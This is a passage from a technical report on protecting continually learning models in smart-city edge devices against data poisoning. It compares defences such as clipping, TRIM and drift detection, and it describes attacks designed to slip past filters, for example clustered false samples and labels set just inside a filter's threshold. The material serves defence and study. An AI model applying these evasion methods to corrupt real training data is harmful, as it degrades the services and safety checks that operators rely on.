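Wide limits stop only crude attacks. If the demand node accepts any total between 20 and 250 kW, it will reject a forged 1,000 kW but train on a forged 150 kW when the true figure is 110 kW. Narrow limits reduce the harm from false data but can also exclude true data when conditions change. If the one-feature model accepts only labels between 0.3 and 0.7, it rejects false labels of 1, and an attacker who knows the limits and sends 0.7 instead causes an average bias of only 0.04. But once the true slope has changed to 0.8,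 the model rejects every true label and can never learn the new value.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, prove that a limit on the overall size of the features is a weak defence for logistic regression. Their attacker adds false samples to the end of the stream to steer the model towards a chosen target. The attack succeeds with

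K > C log(λ/ε)

false samples, where λ is the size of the target's parameters, ε is how close the model must come to the target, and C is a constant that depends on the limit. Because of the logarithm, coming ten times closer requires only a fixed number of extra samples. For small limits, C is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, so halving the permitted size about doubles the attacker's work. It also excludes more of the true readings.

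### Clipping the error

Clipping keeps every sample but limits the error that enters the update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.1 · clip(yₜ − θₜ)

The clip function leaves errors between −0.1 and 0.1 unchanged and replaces errors outside this range with the nearer limit. A false label of 1 has an error of about 0.5, which clip reduces to 0.1. Because every error is limited this way, no single sample can move the slope by more than 0.01.

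When 20% of the labels are false, the upward push on the slope averages 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of error per sample. The true labels pull the slope back by 0.8 times its bias. These effects balance at a bias of 0.025, a quarter of the bias without the defense.

Clipping also slows learning. After the genuine change from 0.5 to 0.8, each clean sample raises the slope by only 0.01 until it reaches 0.7, which takes 20 samples instead of the 11 needed without clipping. The error is then no larger than 0.1, so clipping has no further effect.

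Clipping needs no clean reference data either, but the operator has to choose a limit that suits the normal variation in the readings. If true labels often differ from the forecast by more than the limit, clipping moves the model away from their average and towards their median. Household demand has occasional high peaks, which raise the average more than the median, so a tight limit could make forecasts too low even without an attack. Clipping also stops protecting the model if more than half the samples are false, because an attacker can then move the slope in small steps to any value the node accepts.

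In a model with several features, the size of the update depends on the features as well as the error. A false record with extreme features can therefore change the parameters a lot even if its clipped error is small. Limiting the size of the whole gradient prevents this. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists such limits among the known methods of robust training.

Experiments with Huber regression, an older statistical method that limits the influence of large errors in a similar way, suggest that its protection depends on whether the attacker changes only the labels or the features as well. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested an attack called Flip, which leaves the features unchanged and moves labels to the opposite end of the permitted range. When they added 2% false records to data on warfarin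 doses, the average error of ridge regression, a standard linear method, rose from 8.49 to 10.99, while that of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. The attacks that Jagielski and colleagues used also changed the features, and in one of their tests Huber regression had 3.28 times the mean squared error of an undefended ridge model.

### Filtering by error

A loss-based filter discards any sample on which the current model's loss exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, it removes every sample falsely labeled 1 from the one-feature stream, and the bias disappears.

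An attacker who can track the model's slope could instead send labels exactly 0.1 above it. If these make up a random 20% of the stream, the average bias is 0.025, the same as with clipping. A continuous run is more dangerous because eleven such labels in a row raise the slope to 0.61, and the filter then rejects true labels of 0.5 because their error exceeds 0.1. The true labels no longer correct the slope, so the attacker can keep raising it. A clipped model would also reach 0.61, but it would keep training on the true labels and recover.

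| Defence | Average bias from false labels of 1 | Average bias if the attacker adapts | Clean samples needed to reach 0.7 after a change to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels between 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Accept labels between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | Never reaches it |
| Clip errors at 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 20 |
| Reject errors above 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | Never reaches it |

Both methods that discard samples do better than clipping against the crude attack, but testing only that attack misses their weakness when the attacker adapts or the true slope changes.

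### Filtering by distance

Other filters compare the features with those of earlier samples. For a classifier with two classes, the distance-to-centroid filter accepts a sample with features x and label y if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ

where μ_y is the average of class y and τ is a threshold. It treats all the features alike. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages, μ₊ and μ₋:

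|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

Suppose healthy and faulty pumps have the same average temperature but vibrate differently. The slab filter ignores temperature and checks whether a pump labelled healthy vibrates roughly as healthy pumps do. This makes it harder for an attacker to obscure the difference in vibration that the classifier has to learn.

Wang and colleagues tested both filters, and the limit on overall feature size, with logistic regression on four data sets: tumour measurements, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The streams were short, with 400 samples for the tumour data and 1,000 for each of the others. False samples made up 10% of each stream, at random positions. The attacker knew the model, the filter and the data so far, but not what would come next.

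The slab filter gave the best protection on all four data sets. The limit on feature size gave the worst, although the distance-to-centroid filter was no better on the film reviews. Error rates were mostly lowest when the threshold let through 70% or 90% of the clean samples. Stricter filters removed so much clean data that the classifier learned too slowly.

The difficulty of the task also mattered. On the tumour data, which has only nine features, clean samples quickly repaired the damage. On the film reviews, with 100 features, attacks on weakly defended models could cause more errors than there were false samples. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two extreme cases, each with one false sample per ten clean ones. If the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and its sign determines the class, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean samples. If there are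 10,000 features and each clean sample carries information about only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean samples.

A demand forecast with a handful of features looks more like the easy case. It still resembles the hard one in that the model can learn how demand responds to cold only from cold evenings.

Wang and colleagues also analyse a setting in which the attacker chooses the features but someone else supplies the correct label, as when residents submit photographs and city employees label them. The features and label of each accepted sample determine the direction in which it pushes the classifier's parameters. If no combination of admissible samples pushes the parameters towards the attacker's target, the attacker cannot reach it, however many samples they submit. The researchers did not test this labelling defence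 because they had no suitable way to label new samples for their data sets.

Both distance filters require a set of clean samples that the attacker cannot change. Wang and colleagues calculated the class averages from such a set and then kept them fixed, which stops an attacker from shifting the filter. But fixed averages go out of date as conditions change, and the experiments don't show how quickly this would become a problem because they drew every clean sample from an unchanging data set. On the demand node, a filter set up in autumn might reject readings from the first severe frost as outliers, although the model needs those readings most to learn how demand responds to cold.

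### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Without a trusted clean set, the defender has to set up the filter on data that may already contain false samples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that this can fail badly. They attacked a linear classifier protected by one of five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of the samples in each class. Three were the distance-to-centroid, slab and loss-based filters. The fourth measured each sample's distance from its nearest neighbours, and the fifth looked for samples that did not fit the main patterns in the data.

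An attacker who could add false samples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. For the spam filter, this meant adding about 124 false emails to 4,137 clean ones. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried all failed against the same data-screening filters because they were not designed to avoid detection.

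One of the two methods used in the new attacks is to place the false samples close together. Each sample then has several near neighbours, so a filter that looks for isolated samples may accept it. A loss-based filter may accept the cluster too, because fitting a whole cluster reduces a model's training loss more than fitting one odd sample. Koh and colleagues prove that, with a fixed filter that meets certain mathematical conditions, an attacker can replace any larger set of false samples with two distinct ones, one in each class, repeated often enough. Removing exact duplicates would not help much because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

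The other method works against filters that rely on class averages. False samples making up 3% of the data hardly change these averages, so the attacker can calculate which region the filter accepts and search inside it for the most damaging samples. To speed up the search, the attacker can first choose wrong parameters that fit the training data well but perform badly on new data, then look for samples that would make training produce those parameters. The false samples fit the resulting model, so their errors need not be large.

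*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* makes the same criticism of sanitisation in general, which assumes that false samples lie far from clean ones.

These results come from an attacker who knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and attacks a fixed data set. When Wang and colleagues adapted the clustered attack to online learning, it had little effect because it ignores how the model changes from one sample to the next. Attacks designed for a live stream worked much better. The spam classifier also had more than 5,000 features, which makes false samples much easier to hide than in a forecast with four.

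### Repeated fitting with TRIM

A loss-based filter has a circular problem: the model that measures the errors has already learned from the false samples. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression, deals with this by alternating between fitting the model and choosing the samples. It takes the training data and an estimate of how many samples are false, and works as follows:

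1. Choose a random subset as large as the number of samples believed to be clean, and fit the model to it.
2. Calculate the error of every sample in the full data set, including those left out.
3. Keep the samples with the smallest errors, again as many as should be clean, and fit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining error stops changing.

Suppose the one-feature model has ten labels in its cache, eight true ones of 0.5 and two false ones of 1. TRIM must keep eight, and its initial random choice includes both false ones. The fitted slope is 0.625, so true labels have an error of 0.125 and false ones an error of 0.375. The eight smallest errors all belong to true labels, so the next fit uses only those and gives a slope of 0.5.

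In the researchers' tests, false records made up to 20% of the training data for house prices, loan interest rates and warfarin doses. Their OptP attack increased the MSE of an undefended ridge model by a factor of up to 60. TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the clean model's in every case but one, on the house prices, where it was 6% lower. With RANSAC, a standard method that fits models to random subsets and looks for outliers, the MSE was still 4.66 times the original in one test.

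Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If there are α false samples for every clean one, and TRIM finds the best possible subset, the MSE of an ordinary linear regression is at most

1 + α/(1 − α)

times that of the clean model, measured on at least a share 1 − α of the clean samples. With one false sample for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25. The proof says nothing about the remaining fifth of the clean samples, which might be the cold evenings. TRIM may also stop at a subset that is not the best one, in which case the limit does not apply.

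The experiments do not rule out an attack that evades TRIM, because OptP maximises the error of an undefended model and is not designed to get past the defence. Koh and colleagues found that false samples can have small errors under a poisoned model, so an attacker might evade TRIM by causing it to settle on such a model. The 2026 study *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* has since examined this kind of attack.

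TRIM does not need a clean reference set, but most of the data must be clean and the user must specify how many samples are false. In the example above, estimating one false label instead of two would leave one in the data and give a slope of 0.556. If the estimate is too high, TRIM discards true readings, starting with the most unusual. Müller and colleagues measured both effects on three data sets with 4% false records and found that the error was lowest when the estimate was correct.

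iTrim is a version of TRIM that estimates the number of false samples. It runs TRIM with a series of assumed poisoning rates and measures the error on the samples that remain. The error falls steeply while TRIM is still removing false samples, then levels off, and iTrim stops at that point. On the warfarin data with 2% false records, the median error across seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07 without a defence and fell back to 8.51 with iTrim. Across 26 data sets, iTrim also worked better than TRIM on average when the assumed maximum of 14% was well above the true rate. The method depends on a clear bend in the error curve, which the Flip attack produces because its labels are so extreme. Less extreme labels would make the bend harder to detect, though each false sample would then do less damage.

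On a node that overwrites its cache, TRIM can only compare the samples still in memory. If false readings fill most of the cache in one afternoon, TRIM will treat them as normal and discard the true ones.

### Keeping trusted samples

A node can protect itself against this by keeping a few samples from a period when its readings were known to be correct, such as the days after a technician installed and checked the equipment. It could store these samples in its rehearsal buffer.

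One use for the trusted samples is to train on them together with new ones. If the one-feature model trains on one trusted sample for every new one, and 20% of the new labels are false, only 10% of the training labels are false and the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.05. But after the genuine change to 0.8, half the training data still has the old label of 0.5, so the slope settles at 0.65 and never reaches 0.7.

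The node can also reject any update that makes the model predict the trusted samples less accurately. In the one-feature model, this would block the false label of 1, but it would also block every true label of 0.8.

A similar test did poorly in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments. RONI, a method from research on spam filters, trains a model with and without each sample and rejects the sample if it lowers performance on a small validation set. In the experiments, this set had 50 samples and could contain false ones. In one test, a ridge model's MSE was 18% higher with RONI than with no defense. Jagielski and colleagues argue that RONI suits spam filters, where a single email containing a whole dictionary can do visible damage, but fails when each false sample has only a small effect. Verifying the validation set would keep false samples out of it, but would not make those small effects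 easier to detect.

Trusted samples have to be replaced as conditions change, and each replacement gives an attacker a chance to introduce poisoned data. If the node selects the new samples automatically, for example by keeping those with the largest gradients, it may store the poisoned ones.

### Telling an attack from concept drift

All these defences become less useful when the underlying data changes. For example, if the two newest labels in a cache of ten are 0.8 because the true slope has just changed, TRIM would discard them.

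Many systems that learn from data streams use a separate drift detector to decide when to adapt. Some detectors track the model's error and react when it rises. Others, such as ADWIN, compare the average of older samples with that of newer ones. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe the usual two-stage response in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. When the detector gives a warning, the system starts collecting recent samples and trains a new model on them in the background. If the change grows large enough, the new model replaces the old one.

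This procedure can help an attacker. If a burst of false labels triggers a warning in the one-feature model, those labels fill the buffer, and the replacement model starts with a slope close to 1 instead of approaching that value gradually. The attack on the fan detector exploited the same weakness.

Korycki and Krawczyk point out that false data can also slow a detector's response to a real change. They distinguish attacks that insert individual false samples from attacks that simulate a new concept, meaning a consistent but false relation between features and labels. They argue that existing detectors can't tell either kind of attack from genuine drift because the detectors' designers assumed that every change comes from the data source.

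Korycki and Krawczyk's alternative is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer. Like the autoencoders in anomaly detectors, it learns a compressed description of the current stream and reconstructs new samples from it. A rise in the reconstruction error indicates drift. To stop false samples from distorting the description, they changed how the network calculates its gradients and its energy function, which measures how well a sample fits what the network has learned. The detector therefore responds less to scattered or corrupted samples than to a consistent change.

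The researchers tested the detector against existing ones on fully and sparsely labelled data streams, with different amounts of false data. They introduced a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness, which combines the effects of different levels of attack into one figure. They report that the detector was highly robust. But the tests concerned classifiers, and the theory assumes that samples are independent, which hourly meter readings are not.

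No method that uses only the data stream can detect a perfect forgery. For example, an attacker could submit an exact copy of the fall in load that Alberta recorded. A detector that ignores consistent changes would resist this forgery, but it would also have missed the real fall.

Faulty equipment complicates the decision further. Korycki and Krawczyk give a sudden sensor failure as an example of drift that a system needs to adapt to. The demand node should rely less on a weather sensor that breaks, but if new heating systems change how demand varies with temperature, it should learn the new relation.

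Without outside evidence, a node can delay adapting to an abrupt change. If it waits 24 hours, it will forecast poorly for a day after each genuine change, but an attacker will have to keep up the falsification for a day before it has any effect. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often real changes occur and how much harm the poor forecasts do. Clipping has a similar effect without a fixed waiting period, since a large change takes more samples to learn than a small one. To determine whether a change is real, the node needs information that the attacker does not control, such as readings from other sensors.

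### Proven limits on the damage

Passing a test shows only that a defence withstood the attacks tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can cause more than a certain amount of damage.

After many updates, the slope of the one-feature model is a weighted average of past labels. If every label must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can change a label by at most 1. Falsifying a random 20% of the labels can therefore shift the average slope by at most 0.2. This holds even if the attacker watches the model and adapts every false label to it, because the weights do not depend on the labels.

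The bias in the example is 0.1, half the proven limit of 0.2. The limit covers every possible true label, and an attacker could reach it only if the true label were 0 or 1. The limit depends on the false labels arriving at random. The last five samples carry 41% of the weight, so an attacker who controls those five could shift the slope by up to 0.41, however long the stream had been running.

The limits that Bose and colleagues calculate for adaptive attackers also cover a version of this update with a penalty on large values. The penalty reduces the attacker's influence but also changes what the model learns from clean data. If the one-feature model subtracts a quarter of its current slope from each error, its slope settles at 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 without an attack and at 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 with 20% false labels. The attack shifts the slope by 0.08 instead of 0.1, but even without an attack the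 slope is 0.1 too low.

Such proofs cover less than the word "certified" may suggest. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the slab filter stops an attacker from bringing a classifier to a chosen target, however many false samples the attacker adds. The attacker may still be able to push the classifier to another state that is nearly as harmful. A limit for an average also doesn't apply to a neural network, where the effect of one label depends on all the current parameters.

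### What the defences cost on a small device

The published running times were measured on servers. On Jagielski and colleagues' 32-core machines, TRIM averaged 0.02 seconds on the house-price data, compared with 0.33 seconds for RANSAC, 7.9 seconds for Huber regression and 15.7 seconds for RONI. iTrim averaged about 1.6 minutes per run on six cores of a 2.6 GHz server, across data sets and models that included neural networks. Judging only by clock speed and number of cores, iTrim would need more than 20 minutes on a single core at 1.2 GHz, the speed of Zhu and colleagues' board. A run that long might be acceptable once a day but not after every reading.

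For simple models, counting the operations gives a rough idea of the cost. The following estimates assume a linear model with four features and a cache of 2,300 records, as in the power-plant experiments, with eight bytes per number:

| Defence | Extra data in memory | Arithmetic operations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible ranges | 80 bytes | About 10 per record |
| Clipped errors | 8 bytes | 2 per record |
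| Distance to a fixed average | 40 bytes | About 10 per record |
| Test on 50 trusted records | 2 kilobytes | About 1,000 per update |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 75 kilobytes | About 25,000 per record |
| TRIM on the whole cache | 92 kilobytes, if the node does not already store it | Up to a few million per run |

The board in those experiments could run any of these methods between hourly readings. Many of the most restricted microcontrollers could not hold the full cache that TRIM or a nearest-neighbour filter needs. A cache of 285 records, as in the smart-grid paper, would take only about 11 kilobytes, but it would give TRIM fewer true readings to offset the false ones. These figures exclude energy use, which would have to be measured on the device.

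## Protecting the sensors, checking updates and recovering

The screening methods in the previous section check a reading's value, but a careful attacker can choose a value that passes. Other protections check who sent the reading and what other instruments measured at the same moment. If those fail, the operator can still stop a bad update from taking effect, or undo it later.

### Who sent the reading

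Anyone who can send a correctly formatted message can pose as a meter unless the node receiving it checks the source. *Machine Learning-Based Security Solutions for IoT Networks* (Alfahaid, Alalwany and colleagues, 2025) lists weak authentication and inconsistent encryption among the common weaknesses of connected devices.

A digital signature lets the node check that a reading is genuine. Each meter holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device, and the node holds a matching public key. For every reading, the meter uses its private key to calculate a code from the consumption figure, the time and a running message number. The node can verify this code with the public key but cannot produce one. If someone changes 0.5 kW to 0.6 kW in transit, the code no longer matches the reading. The time and message number let the node reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded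 and sent again later.

If the gateway signs the readings from all 200 meters behind it, an intruder in the gateway can still add 0.1 kW to every home's reading and sign the result. If each meter signs its own readings, the intruder can only delay or drop them. Dropping carefully chosen readings also biases the training data, so the node should treat gaps in the message numbers as a warning.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. These are much longer than older signatures. The shortest in ML-DSA, a 2024 standard of this kind, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common older method. Signing 200 readings an hour would therefore add about 480 kilobytes an hour instead of 13, which is trivial for a fibre link but possibly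 too much for a slow radio network.

Every device needs its own key, since someone who extracted a shared one could sign as any device on the network. Some chips make stored keys very hard to read out. A device can also refuse firmware its manufacturer has not signed, and a switch in the casing can trigger an alert when someone opens it.

### Authentic readings that are false

A signature proves which key signed a reading, but not that the reading is true. If someone warms the weather sensor with a lamp on a freezing evening, its reading of 15 °C will still have a valid signature. The false pollution figures caused by the gauze in Xi'an's air monitors would also have had valid signatures, as would the vibration readings caused by the speaker that imitated a faulty fan. A casing switch would miss the lamp and the speaker because neither requires opening the device. An attacker who takes over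 the device's software can make it sign false readings without learning the key.

The NSA and its partners have the same reservation about content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and editing history. The credentials help establish where the content came from, but not whether it is true.

Identity checks are also only as strict as the registration process. An electricity company issues keys only for the meters it installs, so an attacker can't register fake ones. But if an open air-quality project gives a key to anyone who signs up, one person can register ten fake sensors and get a key for each.

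Proposals for smart-city data often add a blockchain, with the promise that nobody can tamper with the record. The promise rests on chained hashes:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the new record, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H turns any data into a short code, which changes unpredictably if the data changes at all. Altering an old reading changes its hash and every later one, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. In a blockchain, several parties hold copies of the chain and must agree on each new entry.

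A blockchain protects a reading only once it has been recorded. The false 15 °C reading enters the chain like any other, and nobody can then remove it unnoticed. Some designs let participants vote on whether a reading is plausible before they record it. In these designs, the protection comes from comparing readings, which works just as well without a blockchain.

A tamper-evident record is still useful, and it doesn't have to be a blockchain. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only database, partly because it helps trace where bad data came from. They also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run and aborting the run if the check fails. This could block the attack described by Zhu and colleagues, in which the attacker alters cached records and feeds them back into training. However, an intruder with full control of the node could disable the check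 or sign the altered records.

| Attack | Signature made in the sensor | Append-only record | Comparison with independent instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message from an outsider | Stops it | No protection | May reveal it |
| Gateway alters readings | Stops it | No protection if recording starts after the gateway | May reveal it |
| Someone alters stored readings | Reveals it if the node keeps the signatures | Reveals it | May reveal it if the node repeats the comparison |
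| Tampering with the sensor's surroundings | No protection | No protection | May reveal it |
| Attacker controls the sensor's software | No protection | No protection | May reveal it |

### Comparing instruments with one another

The feeder, the cable that supplies the neighbourhood, offers a check on all the household meters together. The power entering it must equal what the homes consume plus what the cables lose as heat. The node can therefore calculate the mismatch

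m = ΣMᵢ + L − F

where Mᵢ is the reading of meter i, L is the estimated loss and F is the power measured at the substation. If the homes draw 100 kW and the cables lose 4 kW, F is 104 kW and the mismatch is zero. An attacker who adds 0.1 kW to each of the 200 meters creates a mismatch of 20 kW. To hide it, the attacker would also have to falsify the feeder measurement.

In practice, the mismatch is rarely exactly zero, because meters don't all report at the same instant and the loss is an estimate. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kW and are independent from hour to hour. The following rates then follow from the bell curve:

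| Alarm threshold | False alarms per year | Chance of detecting 2 kW of false demand | Chance of detecting 5 kW | Chance of detecting 20 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kW in any hour | About 400 | 16% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 kW in any hour | About 24 | 2% | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.22 kW on average over a day | About 1 | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The first two rows give the chance of detection in a single hour, and the last row assumes that the attack lasts all day. The daily check is far more sensitive, but the node may have trained on 24 false readings before the check raises the alarm. The daily check would also do worse on a real feeder if the errors were not independent. Unmetered street lamps or a wrong loss estimate push the mismatch in the same direction for hours, and averaging doesn't remove this bias. An operator would have to measure the errors on the feeder before choosing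 a threshold.

An alarm does not identify the cause or the meter responsible. Electricity theft also produces a mismatch, usually in the opposite direction, because the feeder delivers power that no meter records. If an attacker raises some meters' readings and lowers others by the same amount, the check does not detect it, but a model trained only on the total is unaffected because the total does not change.

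Attack studies sometimes assume a check of this kind instead of testing one. Yousefi and colleagues simulated drones, with between 25% and 50% compromised, and assumed that the system would detect any false energy report outside a chosen range. The results show what attackers can achieve inside that range, but not the check's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

Where no physical total exists, the node can compare neighbouring sensors. Most of the air-quality projects that Marche and colleagues reviewed rely on averaging, on several sensors covering the same area, or on comparison with official stations where available. Official stations make good reference points because a resident's hacked sensor cannot influence them. But an attacker who knows where the stations are could program a sensor on a bus to report accurate readings near them and false ones elsewhere.

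Comparing neighbouring sensors fails once most of them are compromised. Suppose five weather sensors are in similar places, the true temperature is 10 °C and the node excludes any sensor far from the median. If three compromised sensors report 5 °C, the node excludes the two accurate ones. The check then makes the poisoning worse because it removes the only true readings from the training data.

If each sensor has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is about 0.9%. If all five run the same firmware with the same flaw, the chance can be as high as 10%. Buying sensors from different manufacturers may therefore add more security than buying more of the same model.

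Deceiving several kinds of sensors at once is harder than deceiving one kind. In *3D Guard-Layer*, a proposed safety design for edge devices, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) suggest checking sensors such as cameras and accelerometers against each other. A node monitoring a water pump could compare vibration with the motor's electricity use, since a loudspeaker can distort the vibration readings but doesn't affect how much electricity the motor draws.

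### Testing an update before the city relies on it

Outside city services, attackers have already exploited the continuous updating of models after release. NIST (2025) describes campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Others submitted many similar versions of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and caused it to misclassify the family.

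A city can make such attacks harder by having each node train a copy of its model while the original keeps making the decisions. The node tests the copy and puts it into service only if it passes. The NSA and its partners consider verification and validation necessary every time new data enters a model. A node that learns from each reading can't realistically run these checks every hour, but it could test the copy once a day.

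The test needs reference data that the training program can read but not change, and it should report results separately for different conditions. Suppose 200 trusted records include ten from cold evenings, and the model's squared error is normally the same in all conditions. If an attack doubles the squared error on the cold evenings, the overall MSE rises by only 5%. According to NIST, attacks on general accuracy usually show up in standard performance measures, whereas targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against. NIST also cites a proof that attacks on a subgroup of cases cannot always be prevented.

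If the operator accepts any daily update that raises the error by no more than 1% over the previous day's, the error can double in 70 days. The operator can prevent this by comparing each candidate with a fixed version that a person has approved. Updates that reflect genuine changes will eventually fail the same test, so a failure should prompt someone to investigate rather than block the update permanently.

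The operator can also run the new model beside the old one for a while and compare their forecasts. This can mislead if the forecasts are scored against the reported readings. In the one-feature model, the true label is 0.5, and an attacker who sets a random 20% of the labels to 1 moves the slope to 0.6. The poisoned model then appears better, because its MSE against the reported labels is 0.04 and the old model's is 0.05. Against the true labels, the old model has no error and the poisoned one has an MSE of 0.01. The operator therefore needs to score the forecasts against data from a separate source, such as the feeder.

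Kurshan and colleagues propose running backup models, which they call shadow models, in a second layer of circuits stacked on the main chip. The backups monitor the main model and replace it if they detect an attack. In some versions the backups use different sensors, which matters because a backup that trains on the same readings as the main model will learn the same false relation.

Limiting how far a forecast can differ from usual demand reduces the damage if a poisoned model passes every test. Suppose the usual demand at a certain hour is 100 kW and the operator keeps 15 kW in reserve. A poisoned model forecasts 70 kW, but the homes draw 110 kW, which leaves them 25 kW short even with the reserve. If the controller limits the difference to 15 kW, it raises the forecast to 85 kW and the shortfall drops to 10 kW. The same limit does harm on an evening when demand is exceptionally high.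 A correct forecast of 140 kW is cut to 115 kW, and the homes are 10 kW short even with the reserve.

A fixed fallback takes over when the tests fail or the alarms sound. For the demand node, this could be the average demand for that hour and weekday in a year of verified data. The fallback must not learn from new data, or an attacker could poison it too. It also has to be good enough to run the service for days, since an attacker might trigger false alarms to force the city to use it.

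*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it, and that frequent false alarms distract them. If the fallback is manual control, operators need regular practice. The guidance also mentions edge controllers that use small, pre-trained models for jobs such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. Such a model could also serve as the fallback if it does not learn after installation.

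### Going back to an earlier model

After an attack, the operator first has to stop the false readings, or the repaired model will learn them again. Continued training on true readings may then be enough to repair the model, but a forecast damaged in the last cold spell of spring could stay wrong until cold weather returns in autumn.

Rollback is a faster way to recover. The node saves copies of the model as it learns and, after an attack, restores one from before the attack began. Thirty daily copies are useless against an attack that began 40 days ago, so it makes sense to keep older copies at longer intervals. Seven daily, eight weekly and twelve monthly copies cover a year with 27 versions. These take up about 1 kilobyte for a linear model with five parameters, and 10.8 megabytes for a neural network with 100,000 parameters at four bytes each. A single-board computer can easily store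 the larger set, but a small microcontroller can't.

However, rollback erases everything the model has learned since that version, including genuine changes. To relearn these, the node needs to have kept the true readings from that period and train on them again.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular samples while keeping the influence of the rest. In the one-feature model this takes only arithmetic, because the weight of each past label is known. If the last five labels were all 1 instead of 0.5, the errors add 0.205 to the slope, and subtracting that gives the slope the true labels would have produced. The operator needs to know which labels were false and what they should have been.

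A neural network has no such shortcut, because a false sample changes how the network responds to every later one. Exact removal means retraining from a version that was not trained on the sample. NIST describes a defence that would reduce this retraining by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers by vote. A false sample then affects only one model, so the operator could retrain just that one. After a backdoor attack, the operator can also fine-tune the whole model on clean data, but NIST warns that some backdoors survive if only the last few layers change.

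NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces an error in the finished model back to the training samples responsible. Like retraining, it is impossible on a device that has overwritten those samples. Keeping hashes of the samples doesn't help much, because a hash can verify someone else's copy but can't recreate the data.

The conflict is easier to solve for linear regression than for a neural network. If the node fits its model by least squares (the ordinary method, which minimises the MSE over all the data), it can store daily sums instead of readings:

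θ = (Σ A_d)⁻¹ Σ b_d

For each day d, A_d contains the sums of the products of every pair of features, and b_d contains the sums of each feature multiplied by the label. To unlearn a day, the node leaves that day's A_d and b_d out of the totals and recalculates θ. The result is exactly the model it would have had without that day's data. With four features and a constant, each day takes 20 numbers, or 160 bytes, and a year takes 58 kilobytes. The larger of the small microcontrollers can hold that if the model and other software leave enough room.

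With daily sums, the node can remove only whole days of data, not the readings of a single meter. The sums also do not show which days contained false readings, but the node could store one more number for each day, the average feeder mismatch, to help identify them.

Devices with more memory should keep the readings. The NSA and its partners prefer an append-only store but accept that operators may need to delete old material. The demand node would need to store only 8,760 numbers for a year of hourly neighbourhood totals, which reveal much less about individual homes than meter readings do.

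In federated learning, unless secure aggregation prevents it, the server could save every participant's updates and later subtract those of a compromised node. This only approximately removes the node's influence, because the honest nodes computed their subsequent updates from a model that was already poisoned.

### Official advice and binding law

Most official texts on data poisoning are advisory. NIST describes its taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidance. CISA's announcement of the joint data-security guidance, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages infrastructure operators and other organisations to review it. The later guidance on operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment, is also advisory, and its scope includes dams, wastewater treatment and traffic flow.

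Two recommendations in the data-security guidance fit city nodes poorly. The NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in a model's performance more likely indicate drift and abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. But Alberta's lockdowns changed demand abruptly without any attacker, and boiling-frog attacks are gradual by design, so an operator who followed this rule strictly would treat the lockdowns as a likely attack and a boiling-frog attack as likely drift. The agencies also recommend secure multi-party computation for federated learning, but if it hides individual updates, it has the same drawback as secure aggregation.

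The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 15*, published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. If the systems keep learning in service, their developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort future inputs. The navigation model that diverts drivers from a street has this problem. Backup and fail-safe plans are optional under the article.

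Guides to the Act differ in how firmly they present the duty on poisoning. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that high-risk systems must withstand. A paraphrase by Securiti, a data-security company, keeps the Act's qualification that developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning "where appropriate". Neither gives a poisoning rate that a system must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and challenges in implementing them.

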